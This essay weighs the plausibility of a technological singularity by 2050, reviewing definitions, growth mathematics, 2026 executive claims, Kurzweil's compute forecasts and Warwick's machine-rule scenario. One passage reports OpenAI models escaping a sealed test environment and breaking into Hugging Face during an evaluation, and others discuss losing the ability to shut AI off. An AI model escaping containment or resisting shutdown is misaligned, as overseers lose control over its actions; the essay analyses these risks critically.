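# Is a technological singularity plausible by around 2050, and would machines or enhanced humans lead it?

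## What "singularity" means, and how to tell whether one has happened

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives change so fast that human affairs can no longer continue as before, and nobody can predict them as they once could. That intelligence might belong to a computer or to a person with an altered brain. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops being well defined, often because its value goes to infinity, as with 1/x at x = 0.

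Writers have applied the word "singularity" to technology for almost seventy years, with different meanings. The confusion did little harm for most of that time, but in 2026 several leaders of AI companies said that the singularity had begun. Whether they are right depends a good deal on which meaning they intended.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

The earliest known use is in an obituary. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation with his friend, the mathematician and computing pioneer, about the acceleration of technology and of changes in the way people live. The trend gave the appearance, Ulam wrote, of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. This is Ulam's recollection and not a quotation from von Neumann. It is also a single sentence, and there are no thinking machines in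 it. (Ulam added that von Neumann, usually a good forecaster, had expected a new calamity almost immediately after the Second World War, and had been wrong.)

The statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; later writers usually date it to 1965). He claimed that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and defined it as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, it could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it more likely than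 not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

Good's forecast failed, but his argument does not depend on the date. It requires each machine to improve on the last by a worthwhile margin, which he did not show. His definition is also stricter than the argument needs, because a machine that beat every human only at AI research could start the loop.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its modern name and made it seem threatening. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) argued that superhuman intelligence was the essential feature of a singularity. Without it, he thought, people would have an abundance of new technology that they never properly absorbed. He reasoned that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster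 by running "what if" experiments in their heads. Minds that ran such experiments much faster still would, he argued, be as far from humans as humans are from other animals.

Vinge listed four ways to get there:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, wake up as a single superhuman entity;
- interfaces so intimate that the people using them count as superhuman;
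- biological improvements to the human intellect.

The last two involve enhancing humans, and networks fall somewhere in between, so the question of whether machines or enhanced humans would lead has been part of the subject from early on. Vinge suspected that enhancing humans might be the easier route.

He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. About four years of that window remain. He based the prediction largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he also described how it could fail. Hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of chip design, leaving the world with very powerful machines that never woke up.

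### Three meanings that pull apart

By the 2000s people were using "singularity" for several theses. The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a much bolder one.

On the *accelerating change* reading, technological progress speeds up further progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The stronger version adds that progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can date future inventions fairly precisely. Ray Kurzweil, who expects the singularity in 2045, holds this view.

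In the *horizon* reading, Vinge argues that human brains have produced every advance so far, and that a future shaped by better brains will be fundamentally different. The bold version is that such a future is absolutely unpredictable, just as you couldn't predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves unless you played at its level.

The *intelligence explosion* is Good's loop. In its bold version, each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. One is the threshold, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads to 0.9 others, a single initial improvement yields ten in total and the process dies out. If each leads to 1.1 others, every round is larger than the one before and the total grows without limit.

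Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the bold ones conflict. Suppose someone predicts what computers will do in 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That forecast contradicts the horizon claim, which is that we can't predict what happens after that point. It also assumes that chip design will keep to a human timetable after faster minds have taken it over, which contradicts the explosion thesis. The explosion and horizon claims are also in tension, since "intelligence will climb until it meets physical limits" is itself a prediction about what happens beyond the horizon.

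Of the three bold claims, absolute unpredictability looks the hardest to defend, because people can still predict some things about a system that outclasses them. A novice playing Deep Blue, for example, cannot predict its next move but can confidently predict that it will win.

None of these theses is the same as human-level AI or superintelligence, which are levels of ability in a system rather than events in the world. Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as a skilled human. A superintelligence greatly exceeds the best human minds in virtually all fields. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) defined the singularity as a chain of events in which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. Most of the dispute is about that speed. There would be no explosion if human-level AI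 arrived and then improved at the old pace, or if superintelligence came after a century of small steps, and either could happen.

Some people believe AGI has arrived but reject talk of a singularity. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said in March 2026 that AGI had effectively arrived. A few months later he dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* These statements are consistent, though both may be wrong.

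### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

The mathematical metaphor has a precise version, and it shows why "exponential" is the wrong word for an explosion in the strict sense.

Let x stand for some quantity, such as economic output or the ability of AI systems, with a starting value of 1. Under exponential growth, the increase each year is proportional to x. At a continuous 4% a year, dx/dt = 0.04x, and x doubles about every 17 years, for ever. It becomes very large but is finite at every date.

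If the growth rate itself rises in proportion to x, as it would if smarter systems were proportionally faster at making smarter systems, then x grows hyperbolically, with dx/dt = kx². With k = 0.04 per year and x starting at 1, the solution is x = 1/(1 − 0.04t). Growth again begins at 4% a year, but the first doubling takes 12.5 years, the second 6.25, and the third a little over three. The doubling times add up to 25 years, so x becomes infinite at year 25.

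| Year | Exponential (x) | Hyperbolic (x) | Hyperbolic growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4% |
| 12.5 | 1.6 | 2 | 8% |
| 18.75 | 2.1 | 4 | 16% |
| 24 | 2.6 | 25 | 100% |
| 25 | 2.7 | infinite | infinite |

No real quantity can become infinite. On this schedule the thirtieth doubling would take less than a second, which is too short for a factory to double its output or a laboratory to finish an experiment. Energy and materials would run short well before that. So the equation must stop describing the world, and some slower process must take over, before the date at which the equation reaches infinity.

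The ceiling keeps the quantity from becoming infinite but still leaves plenty of room for upheaval. If the hyperbolic process reached its limit at a thousand times the starting level, it would get there shortly before year 25, while steady growth at 4% would take more than 170 years.

Another difference between the two curves is that an exponential has no special point where growth takes off. The neuroscientist Anil Seth says in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* that from anywhere on such a curve, the road ahead looks impossibly steep and the road behind looks flat. Feeling that we have reached a turning point is therefore no evidence that we have, because people would have felt the same at every earlier date.

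### The declarations of 2026

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, closed Google's developer conference in May by saying that humanity stood in "the foothills of the singularity". He told Semafor that he takes the word to mean "the era that we're in". This is accelerating change in its loosest form, and it is hard to imagine what would refute it. He was more exact in an interview for Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), saying that AI coding agents were making engineers much more productive, which he called "soft self-improvement", and that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030. He also admitted to choosing somewhat provocative terms to get governments and economists to prepare, though even "foothills" implies that the singularity itself has not arrived.

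Elon Musk went further, posting "We are in the Singularity" on 22 July in response to a post about recent AI advances, without defining the term. About a week later, he said that AI was already superhuman at many things, as Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported. That is true, but Good's definition requires superhuman ability at every intellectual activity, and his intelligence explosion requires more than ability, because machines must then design better machines in a repeating loop.

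In a podcast interview released on 25 July, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took him to mean that AI could now improve itself and might prove difficult to control. His earlier writing suggests a milder meaning, in which change accelerates and AI begins to contribute to its own improvement, but people remain in charge. In his June 2025 essay, "The Gentle Singularity", he described a gradual transformation in which each new capability becomes routine. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026) contrasted this with Kurzweil's unmistakable break. Shivam noted that Altman also described a "larval" form of recursive self-improvement in the essay, and distinguished it from a system that rewrites its own code autonomously.

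Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made the most carefully argued declaration in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October, *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026). He quoted Vinge but used his own definition, that AI speeds up science and technology so drastically that humans struggle to keep up. As evidence, he said that Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years, that AI had supplied core insights for long-standing mathematical problems, that researchers had used it to design viruses from scratch, and that it increasingly operated laboratory equipment by itself. Much the same idea of a singularity appears throughout *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026), on the mood among Silicon Valley's leaders.

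These large changes show what AI can do, but Clark only predicted that science as a whole will speed up in the coming years. By his own definition, then, he had good evidence that the cause was in place, but only a forecast that the effect would follow. He also told economists and policymakers what to expect and how to share the benefits, which would be impossible if the future were hidden behind Vinge's "opaque wall". Clark acknowledged that he is both describing these events and helping to bring them about.

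Most of the researchers who replied judged the speakers' claims by an older, stricter meaning of the word. Shivam collected several responses first given to Business Insider. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that even Altman believed the threshold had been met, since Altman had recently said that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Russell's objection seems decisive if "singularity" means an explosion, because a company cannot already be inside a self-sustaining loop that its chief executive expects to be partly built in two years. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville rejected the looser usage, saying that rapid progress "is not itself the singularity".

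The philosopher Nick Bostrom was less sure that anyone could tell. He compared the situation to falling into a black hole, where a traveller crosses the event horizon without noticing and can no longer return. Vinge's horizon is instead a limit on how far ahead we can see. Bostrom saw only "first stirrings" of the explosion, because current systems cannot keep learning from experience. In remarks that The Week quoted, he said working with one is like having a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job.

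In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, complained that none of the executives had defined the term, then checked the definitions one at a time. He argued that technology had not escaped control, because people could still shut it off. He also argued that humans had not merged with machines, as one of Kurzweil's criteria requires, and that AI had not reached Good's standard. Of ten tasks that he thought an AI matching the best humans should manage, he counted at most two that current systems could do. That count was his own and dates from the summer. His argument about control does not depend on the count, but it leaves open whether anyone would shut the technology off, and Marcus himself blamed greed for the fact that nobody does.

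Days before Altman's interview came out, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The author James Barrat took this as proof that AI had slipped from human control. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. The models had been pursuing a task that humans gave them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. Jackson has the stronger argument about whether this was a singularity, but the episode was still a serious failure of containment.

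Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, writing for the University of Sydney (2026), object to the concept itself. They took the singularity to require both recursion and machine intelligence that exceeds ours. As The Week reported, they denied that humans and machines can be ranked on a single scale, because AI vastly exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. If they are right, there may never be a day on which AI "becomes smarter than humans". An intelligence explosion would still be possible, though, if machines became good enough at improving machines.

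### Three tests

Since the word will not settle anything, it helps to ask three narrower questions, each of which evidence could answer.

The research test is whether AI research runs without humans. To pass, AI systems would have to repeatedly choose what to investigate, run the experiments, judge the results and produce a more capable successor. Using AI to write code for AI is not enough. The Cambridge computer scientist Jon Crowcroft pointed out to Live Science that people have used tools to make better tools since the Stone Age, and that programmers have long done so with compilers. In August 2026, according to Axios, humans still selected the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

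The growth test is whether science and the economy are growing several times faster than before. Steady exponential growth fails because its rate stays the same, however steep the curve looks. An economy that moved from 4% to 16% growth a year would double in a little over four years instead of about 17, and the change would be obvious. Faster growth in science is harder to measure, since AI makes it easier to write papers as well as to make discoveries. AI could also pass the research test long before this one, if laboratories advanced quickly while companies, courts and power grids changed at their usual pace.

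The control test is whether governments, companies and voters together have lost the practical ability to stop or redirect what AI systems do. It is the hardest of the three to apply, for Bostrom's reason. A working off switch is good evidence of control only if someone is willing to press it, and people might gradually lose that willingness as they delegate more decisions, in an economy growing at 4% a year.

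## Ray Kurzweil's forecast for 2045

Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecast of when the singularity will happen, and he published the arithmetic behind it so others can check it. Kurzweil is an American inventor, known for early speech-recognition software, who has worked on AI since the 1960s. In 1999 he predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that human judges who questioned it by text could not tell it from a person. In 2005 he put the singularity at 2045. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he kept both dates and wrote that the world was still on schedule.

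Kurzweil's definition of the singularity has changed more than his dates. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) described a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. *A singularity q + a* (Kurzweil, 2005), a set of questions and answers about that book, defined it slightly more precisely as the point when people with unenhanced brains can no longer follow technical progress. In the 2024 book, the singularity is a merger in which people connect their brains to computers in the cloud and gain millions of times their biological computing power. In an interview for BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, he described 2045 as the point "where we no longer have control of AI".

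These are different events, because people might lose control of AI without merging with it, or fail to keep up with technology that other people still control. Only one version comes with a calculation, which is about how much computing power the world will build.

### Why sixteen years after human-level AI

Kurzweil expects machines to redesign themselves in ever faster cycles, but he puts the singularity sixteen years after machines first match human intelligence. That gap looks long if Good was right about an intelligence explosion. Kurzweil dates the singularity by the total amount of machine intelligence, and he doesn't think one machine that matches one person is enough, since it adds only a single mind to a world of billions.

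Kurzweil estimated that by the early 2030s the computers built each year would have roughly the capacity of all living human brains. He did not count that as the singularity, because it would not yet profoundly expand human intelligence. He dated the singularity to 2045, when he projected that the computers built in a single year would have a billion times the capacity of all human intelligence in 2005.

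AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructed Kurzweil's argument in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* and could not find a reason for setting the threshold at a billion times the capacity of the human race. The group thought the figure might serve as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should already have happened, but saw no reason why the events of the early 2030s would not be disruptive enough. This seems right, because a machine workforce with the capacity of the whole human race, able to copy a skill from one member to all the others, would surely change the world without a further billionfold increase. If capacity is what matters, Kurzweil's own reasoning allows a singularity ten years before 2045.

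Yudkowsky's objection to extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI points in the other direction, and it applies to all sixteen years between Kurzweil's two dates. Kurzweil can answer that better design tools have always been part of the trend, but a designer that needs no human engineer is a bigger change.

### The calculation

Kurzweil began with the brain. He took estimates of the computing power needed to do the work of one region, then scaled them up. The roboticist Hans Moravec had calculated that the image-processing part of the retina makes about ten million detections of edges and movement per second, and that a computer needs about a hundred instructions for each. That comes to 10⁹ instructions per second for 0.02 grams of nerve cells. The brain is about 75,000 times heavier, so it would need roughly 10¹⁴. Similar reasoning from a model of the hearing system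 also led to about 10¹⁴, and a simulation of part of the cerebellum led to 10¹⁵. To be cautious, Kurzweil used 10¹⁶. (He thought that copying a particular person's mind, down to the connections between neurons, might take 10¹⁹.)

Ten billion people at 10¹⁶ operations per second each make 10²⁶ for humanity. Kurzweil then projected when $1,000 would buy each amount.

| What $1,000 buys | Operations per second | Kurzweil's date |
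|---|---|---|
| One human brain | 10¹⁶ | around 2020 |
| A thousand human brains | 10¹⁹ | 2030 |
| All human brains | 10²⁶ | mid-2040s |

The factor of a billion comes from the last row. Kurzweil assumed that the world would spend about $1 trillion a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000. If each $1,000 buys 10²⁶ operations per second, a year's spending buys 10³⁵, a billion times humanity's 10²⁶.

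Going from 10¹⁶ in 2020 to 10²⁶ in 2045 means a ten-billionfold improvement in 25 years. That takes about 33 doublings, or one every nine months.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his book, Kurzweil (2005) gave the curve he had fitted to twentieth-century machines. Its doubling time shrinks from about eleven months in 2023 to eight in 2049, and $1,000 does not buy 10²⁶ operations per second until 2049. In 2045 it buys about a fortieth of that. The four-year gap matters little in a forecast this long, but it shows that 2045 was a rounded judgement.

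### How fast computing is getting cheaper

The research group Epoch AI has measured the same kind of quantity for AI chips, dividing the total performance of the chips sold each quarter by the money spent on them. Between early 2023 and the end of 2025, performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year after inflation, which means it doubled every 1.7 years (with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 2.3 years). It barely improved until mid-2024, then rose rapidly as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The rate looks much the same over a longer period, since Nvidia's GB300 chip delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016.

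At 1.7 years each, 33 doublings take about 56 years instead of 25.

The starting point is also lower than Kurzweil expected. At the end of 2025, $1,000 spent on AI chips bought about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ bit-operations per second, a unit that multiplies each operation by the number of bits it handles. Even if each bit-operation counted as a full operation, this would be a seventh of what he expected for 2020. Counted in 8-bit operations, it is less than a fiftieth. If each bit-operation is counted as a full operation and Epoch AI's rate holds, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ operations per second in about 2087.

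The 2087 date is too uncertain to treat as a forecast, because it extrapolates sixty years from three years of data. The measurements also use advertised peak speeds and an average over all purchases. Google's chips were the best value, at about two and a half times better than average, partly because Google pays only what they cost to procure. But no correction for these issues comes close to closing the forty-year gap between 2045 and 2087.

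Kurzweil's later figures also imply a slower pace. In a 2024 book, he wrote that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. That is thirteen and a half doublings in about eighteen years, or one every sixteen months, whereas in 2005 he had put the rate at about one a year. Other comparisons in the book work out to a doubling every nineteen months since 1959 and every eighteen months between 1969 and 2016. His data suggest some acceleration, as he claims, but his forecast requires a doubling every nine months. At one every sixteen months, the ten-billionfold improvement would take 44 years.

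The slower rate also makes the forecast more sensitive to mistakes about the brain. Kurzweil argued that such mistakes hardly mattered, because even a thousandfold underestimate would delay the singularity by only about eight years. A thousandfold increase requires ten doublings, which would take seventeen years at 1.7 years each.

### Cheaper chips and bigger budgets

The world's computing power has still been growing quickly, because spending on chips has soared. Purchases of the chips that Epoch AI tracked rose from about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Buyers were spending sixteen times as much, and each dollar bought two and a half times as much performance. The new capacity bought each quarter therefore rose fortyfold in under three years, doubling about every six months.

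That is faster than Kurzweil's nine months, but about three quarters of the doublings came from higher spending. Another sixteenfold increase would raise spending to nearly $4 trillion a year, and one more would raise it to about $60 trillion, roughly half of the world economy's current annual output. Higher spending can therefore bring a milestone forward by several years, but it cannot produce 33 doublings.

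If spending instead settled at Kurzweil's $1 trillion a year while chips kept improving at the measured rate, a year's production would match all human brains in about 2036 on the generous count, or 2041 with 8-bit operations. Kurzweil predicted the early 2030s, so he would be off by ten years at most. The billionfold milestone would be more than forty years late, because an error in the doubling time adds to the delay with every doubling.

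The 2024 definition is easier to meet, because extending one mind a millionfold takes 10²² operations per second. On the same generous assumptions, that much computing power would cost $1 million in the late 2040s and $1,000 in the mid-2060s. If merging with machines required only computing power, a few rich people might do it not long after 2045.

### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil argued that the doublings should continue and even speed up because of a general law of evolution that he applied to both living things and technology.

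Kurzweil's forecast starts from a feedback loop in which each generation of technology helps people build the next, as when engineers use computers to design better computers. In the appendix to his 2005 book, he wrote this as an equation. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers. If computing power is proportional to W, and new knowledge arrives in proportion to computing power, then dW/dt = kW and knowledge grows exponentially. The vulnerable assumption is that doubling computing power always doubles the rate of discovery, however much people already know. If good ideas become harder to find, knowledge will grow more slowly than this.

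Kurzweil also argued that success attracts money, so resources grow exponentially too. This makes the result a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate also grows exponentially. As evidence he offered a series of 49 calculators and computers, from which he estimated that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Later measurements do not continue that progression. He rejected hyperbolic growth, which would reach infinity in a finite time, because matter and energy are finite. His forecast therefore contains no mathematical singularity, and he calls the word a metaphor.

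The obvious objection is that exponential growth always stops. Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, argued that real growth follows an S-curve, which looks exponential early on and then flattens. If the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling has been reached, it is still 99% of its original value at 1% of the ceiling and 90% at 10%, so somebody looking at early data could easily miss the slowdown. Modis thought that a process at the bend Kurzweil described could grow perhaps another hundredfold, far short of ten billionfold.

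Kurzweil agrees that individual technologies reach their limits, but he argues that another method then takes over, so that a series of S-curves adds up to an exponential. Computing had already moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional molecular computing to follow. The physical limits of computation are also very far away, so physics does not rule out further progress.

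This is a respectable answer, but four past takeovers are not many to infer a law from, and a fifth might not arrive on time. After 2019, silicon chips designed for AI kept performance per dollar rising. That is evidence against the view that progress would stop, but molecular computing has not replaced silicon.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected to Kurzweil's claim that exponential growth has a bend. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that several trends were reaching "the knee of the curve", after which growth becomes explosive, and in 2024 he placed the start of the steep part in the early 2020s. But an exponential has no knee, as Seth's remark about the road ahead and the road behind implies. A graph of ten doublings seems to turn upwards near the end, while a graph of twenty on the same sheet of paper seems to turn upwards ten doublings later.

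Kurzweil defines the knee as the stage at which people begin to notice the trend, which makes the idea partly defensible. His example is a lake on which lily pads keep doubling. When they cover just under 1% of the surface, the owner thinks he can safely go on holiday. Seven doublings later, they have covered the lake and killed the fish. This example has a real turning point because the lake's area is limited. Computing power might similarly matter much more once it approaches that of a brain, but we cannot tell from the shape of the curve where such a threshold lies. The example also fits Modis's view rather well, because the lily pads stop spreading once they have covered the lake.

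Kurzweil argues that technology continues an acceleration that began in biological evolution. His evidence is a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the computer, which plots how long ago each one happened against the time until the next, on logarithmic axes. The points lie close to a straight line, with the gaps between milestones shrinking towards the present. The biologist PZ Myers complained that Kurzweil had hand-picked the milestones, and that a different choice could produce a different line.

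To answer the charge that he had chosen events to suit himself, Kurzweil presented fifteen lists compiled by other people and institutions, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. They showed much the same trend. This is a good answer, but the compilers might share a bias, since they were all looking back from modern times.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, showed that the chart would make a singularity look imminent at any date, because people remember the recent past in more detail. A historian might list one great event from 1,000 years ago, one from 500, one from 250 and one from 125. Each gap is half the one before, and the line runs straight to today. A historian with the same habits in 1900 would have drawn a line to 1900. The chart therefore cannot support 2045 in particular. The computing figures are much better evidence,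 because a machine's price and speed do not depend on what people remember.

### His record

Kurzweil's admirers often say that 86% of his predictions have come true, a figure based on his own assessment. In 2010 he reviewed 147 predictions he had made for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct and 12 essentially correct. The figure appears in the full title of *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*, a newsletter article by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who calls Kurzweil a mentor.

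Others have graded Kurzweil's predictions less generously than he did. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to mark the predictions for 2009. They found them about evenly divided between right and wrong, which he thought was pretty good for a ten-year forecast of technology. He later repeated the exercise with about a hundred statements that Kurzweil had made in 1999 about 2019, and the volunteers judged more than half of them plainly false. These grades depend heavily on how strictly one reads a prediction about, say, how common a device will be. Still, volunteers with no stake in the answer are better judges than the forecaster, and the longer forecast did worse, which is worrying for anyone relying on a forty-year one.

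The dated predictions in his 2005 questions and answers give a sense of where he goes wrong.

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Supercomputers reach 10¹⁶ operations per second around 2010 | Japan's K computer did so in 2011 |
| $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ operations per second by 2020 | Still out of reach at the end of 2025 |
| Effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s | Nobody has one |
| Biotechnology overcomes most major diseases and dramatically slows ageing in the 2010s | Did not happen |
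| Nanotechnology matures in the 2020s, with tabletop machines that make almost anything | No such machines, with three years left |
| Hardware and software to match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s | Open |

Kurzweil was nearly right about supercomputers, too hopeful about the price of computing, and badly wrong about medicine, even though the underlying trend in biology was faster than his predictions required. By his own count, the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by about 99.997%. The neuroscientist David Linden had warned that Kurzweil was confusing the collection of biological data with insight into biology. The history of genome sequencing supports that warning, because the drop in cost did not make cures cheap.

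Kurzweil has postponed his medical predictions. He told BBC Science Focus that scientists would solve ageing within five to ten years, and that between about 2029 and 2035 medicine would begin to add at least a year of life expectancy for every year that passes. His 2045 forecast depends on medicine and nanotechnology, the two fields in which he has been most wrong, because the merger in his later definition of the singularity requires nanotechnology to work safely inside living brains.

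### Will human-level AI arrive by 2029?

Kurzweil's date for human-level AI has held up much better than his later date, 2045, for the singularity. He recalled that when he announced the earlier date in 1999, experts at a Stanford conference expected human-level AI to take about a hundred years. Hassabis now gives almost the same date as Kurzweil.

Kurzweil was right partly for the wrong reasons. He expected researchers to work out the brain's methods by scanning it and then copy them into software. Instead, they trained large neural networks on huge amounts of data, without first understanding the brain. But he was correct that hardware would come first and make the software possible. Researchers had known about neural networks since the 1950s, but the approach advanced rapidly only once computing became cheap enough. $1,000 still doesn't buy as much computing power as a brain has, but this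 matters little for his 2029 forecast. An AI company can spend billions on one system, so human-level AI can arrive long before an ordinary person could afford the hardware to run it.

Outsiders have also tended to underestimate the field. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, an AI expert at MIT, said that describing a picture's content would be among the hardest tasks for a machine and was at least two decades away. The following month, according to Kurzweil, Google presented a system that could do it.

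It is less clear what would count as success in 2029. Kurzweil originally predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test, and he has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules stricter than most versions of the test. He said on the radio programme Science Friday that he had also predicted AGI for the same year. A machine could pass the test and still fail at much of the work humans do, so he might win the bet before AGI arrived.

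Kurzweil has not brought forward his 2029 date for AGI. In a podcast interview with Diamandis, quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he repeated that date and disagreed with Musk, who had said 2026. Kurzweil expected AI in 2026 to remind people of AGI in many ways without convincing them, and thought they might be convinced in 2027 or 2028. The disagreement between Huang and Marcus over whether AGI is already here fits that description well. The advertised programme for a five-hour conversation with Kurzweil at MIT on 4 May 2026 included the question of what the world would look like "when AGI arrives in 2029".

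## Kevin Warwick's forecast: machines in charge, unless humans become cyborgs

Kevin Warwick expects intelligent machines to take control of human affairs, and he thinks people can avoid living under them only by becoming partly machine. Kurzweil also expects humans to merge with machines, but he sees this as the happy result of a long trend rather than an escape from machine rule.

Warwick is an English engineer who in 1988 became professor of cybernetics, the study of communication and control in humans and machines, at the University of Reading. He built small robots there that learned on their own to avoid walls, and he twice had doctors implant electronics in his arm.

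### What he predicted, and for when

Warwick put his case to a general audience in *Come in humans, your time is up* (Warwick, 1997). He gave no year, but wrote that machines would be about as intelligent as people at some point in the "not too distant future". He said people should then be ready for a life of slavery, with human farms and perhaps human pets.

The publisher of his book *March of the Machines* (Warwick, 1997), which came out the day before the article, was less cautious. It suggested in one description that robots could be as intelligent as humans in ten years, and on the jacket it gave a range of ten to fifty years for robots to overtake humans. Publishers write this sort of text to sell books, so the figures may not be Warwick's own.

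The year 2050 comes from the title of the second chapter, "In the Year 2050", of *In the Mind of the Machine*, the 1998 revised edition of Warwick's book. *Re: MEDIA: Professor cyborg* (Fehlinger, 1999), a mailing-list post, quotes long passages from the chapter. In these passages, machines keep humans as labourers to work on rough ground and in awkward spaces. The machines castrate the labourers and trim their brains to remove anger, depression and abstract thought. A labourer starts work at age twelve, works almost sixteen hours a day and is incinerated when worn out, usually at 27 or 28. A few wild humans hide underground from poison gas.

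Andrew (1999), reviewing *In the Mind of the Machine* for the journal *Kybernetes*, called this a "worst-case" scenario, which seems the fairest reading. The labour camps are the least believable part, because machines that could operate on the brains of a workforce could surely build a robot that climbs. But this hardly makes the scenario less alarming, because the machines in the chapter also kill the people they have no use for.

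Marshall, who met Warwick for the magazine *Computing*, reported his prediction that humans *could* be at the mercy of computers by 2050. Warwick came closest to a dated forecast in Salon's *Professor cyborg*, a 1999 interview where he said computers with at least roughly the power of human brains were 20 to 30 years away. That range ends in 2029, the year Kurzweil chose for human-level AI. But Kurzweil named a test that a machine would have to pass, while Warwick's "power" could mean either hardware or ability.

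| Where the date appears | What would happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's description, 1997 | Robots could be as intelligent as humans | about 2007 |
| Book jacket, 1997 | Robots more intelligent than humans | 2007 to 2047 |
| Chapter in the 1998 edition | Machines rule and use humans as labour | 2050 |
| Salon, 1999 | Computers match the power of human brains | 2019 to 2029 |

His later statements are mostly vaguer. *I, Cyborg* (Warwick, 2004), first published in Britain in 2002, starts from the belief that machines will "eventually" make the important decisions. In Gizmodo's *Watch an Interview With the World's First Cyborg*, twelve years after his first implant, he warned that people would someday switch on a machine they could not switch off. He told Imanol R.H. (2012), in *Cíborgs. Entrevista con Kevin Warwick*, that if intelligent machines acted independently of humans, he could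 see only catastrophe. In Dazed's *Becoming cyborgs*, he gave humans "as we know them" another 50 to 100 years, but he was talking about people adopting cyborg abilities, not about machines conquering them.

Warwick's forecast was milder still in January 2026, when the BBC asked several experts to describe 2050. He told Cress, in *AI teachers and cybernetics*, that doctors would partly treat conditions such as schizophrenia by stimulating the brain electrically, and that more people would have enhancements like those he had tried, so that "your brain and body can be in different places". The article reports nothing from him about machines taking charge, but it gives him only a few lines, so the omission is weak evidence that he has changed his mind.

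### The argument

Warwick did not number his premises, but four steps recur in his articles, books and interviews:

1. Humans rule the other animals because they are the most intelligent, not because they are strong or fast.
2. Machines will become far more intelligent than humans, since a network can keep growing and a brain cannot.
3. People will come to depend on intelligent machines too much to switch them off.
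4. Machines will therefore rule, unless people connect their own brains to machine intelligence.

Warwick's forecast depends heavily on what "intelligence" means, and Don Braben complained in *New Scientist* in 1997 that Warwick had failed to define it precisely. Andrew, more specifically, noticed that for most of the book Warwick equates intelligence with the power to dominate. This makes it true by definition that the most intelligent species dominates, but it does not show whether a machine that was brilliant at planning or mathematics would do so.

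In his next book, *QI*, Warwick instead treated intelligence as having many dimensions and devised a test that people could adapt to their own view of what mattered, according to Times Higher Education's *Slaves of the machines* (2000). This avoids the circularity, but a machine could then be ahead of us on some dimensions and behind on others, and Warwick would have to say which ones bring power.

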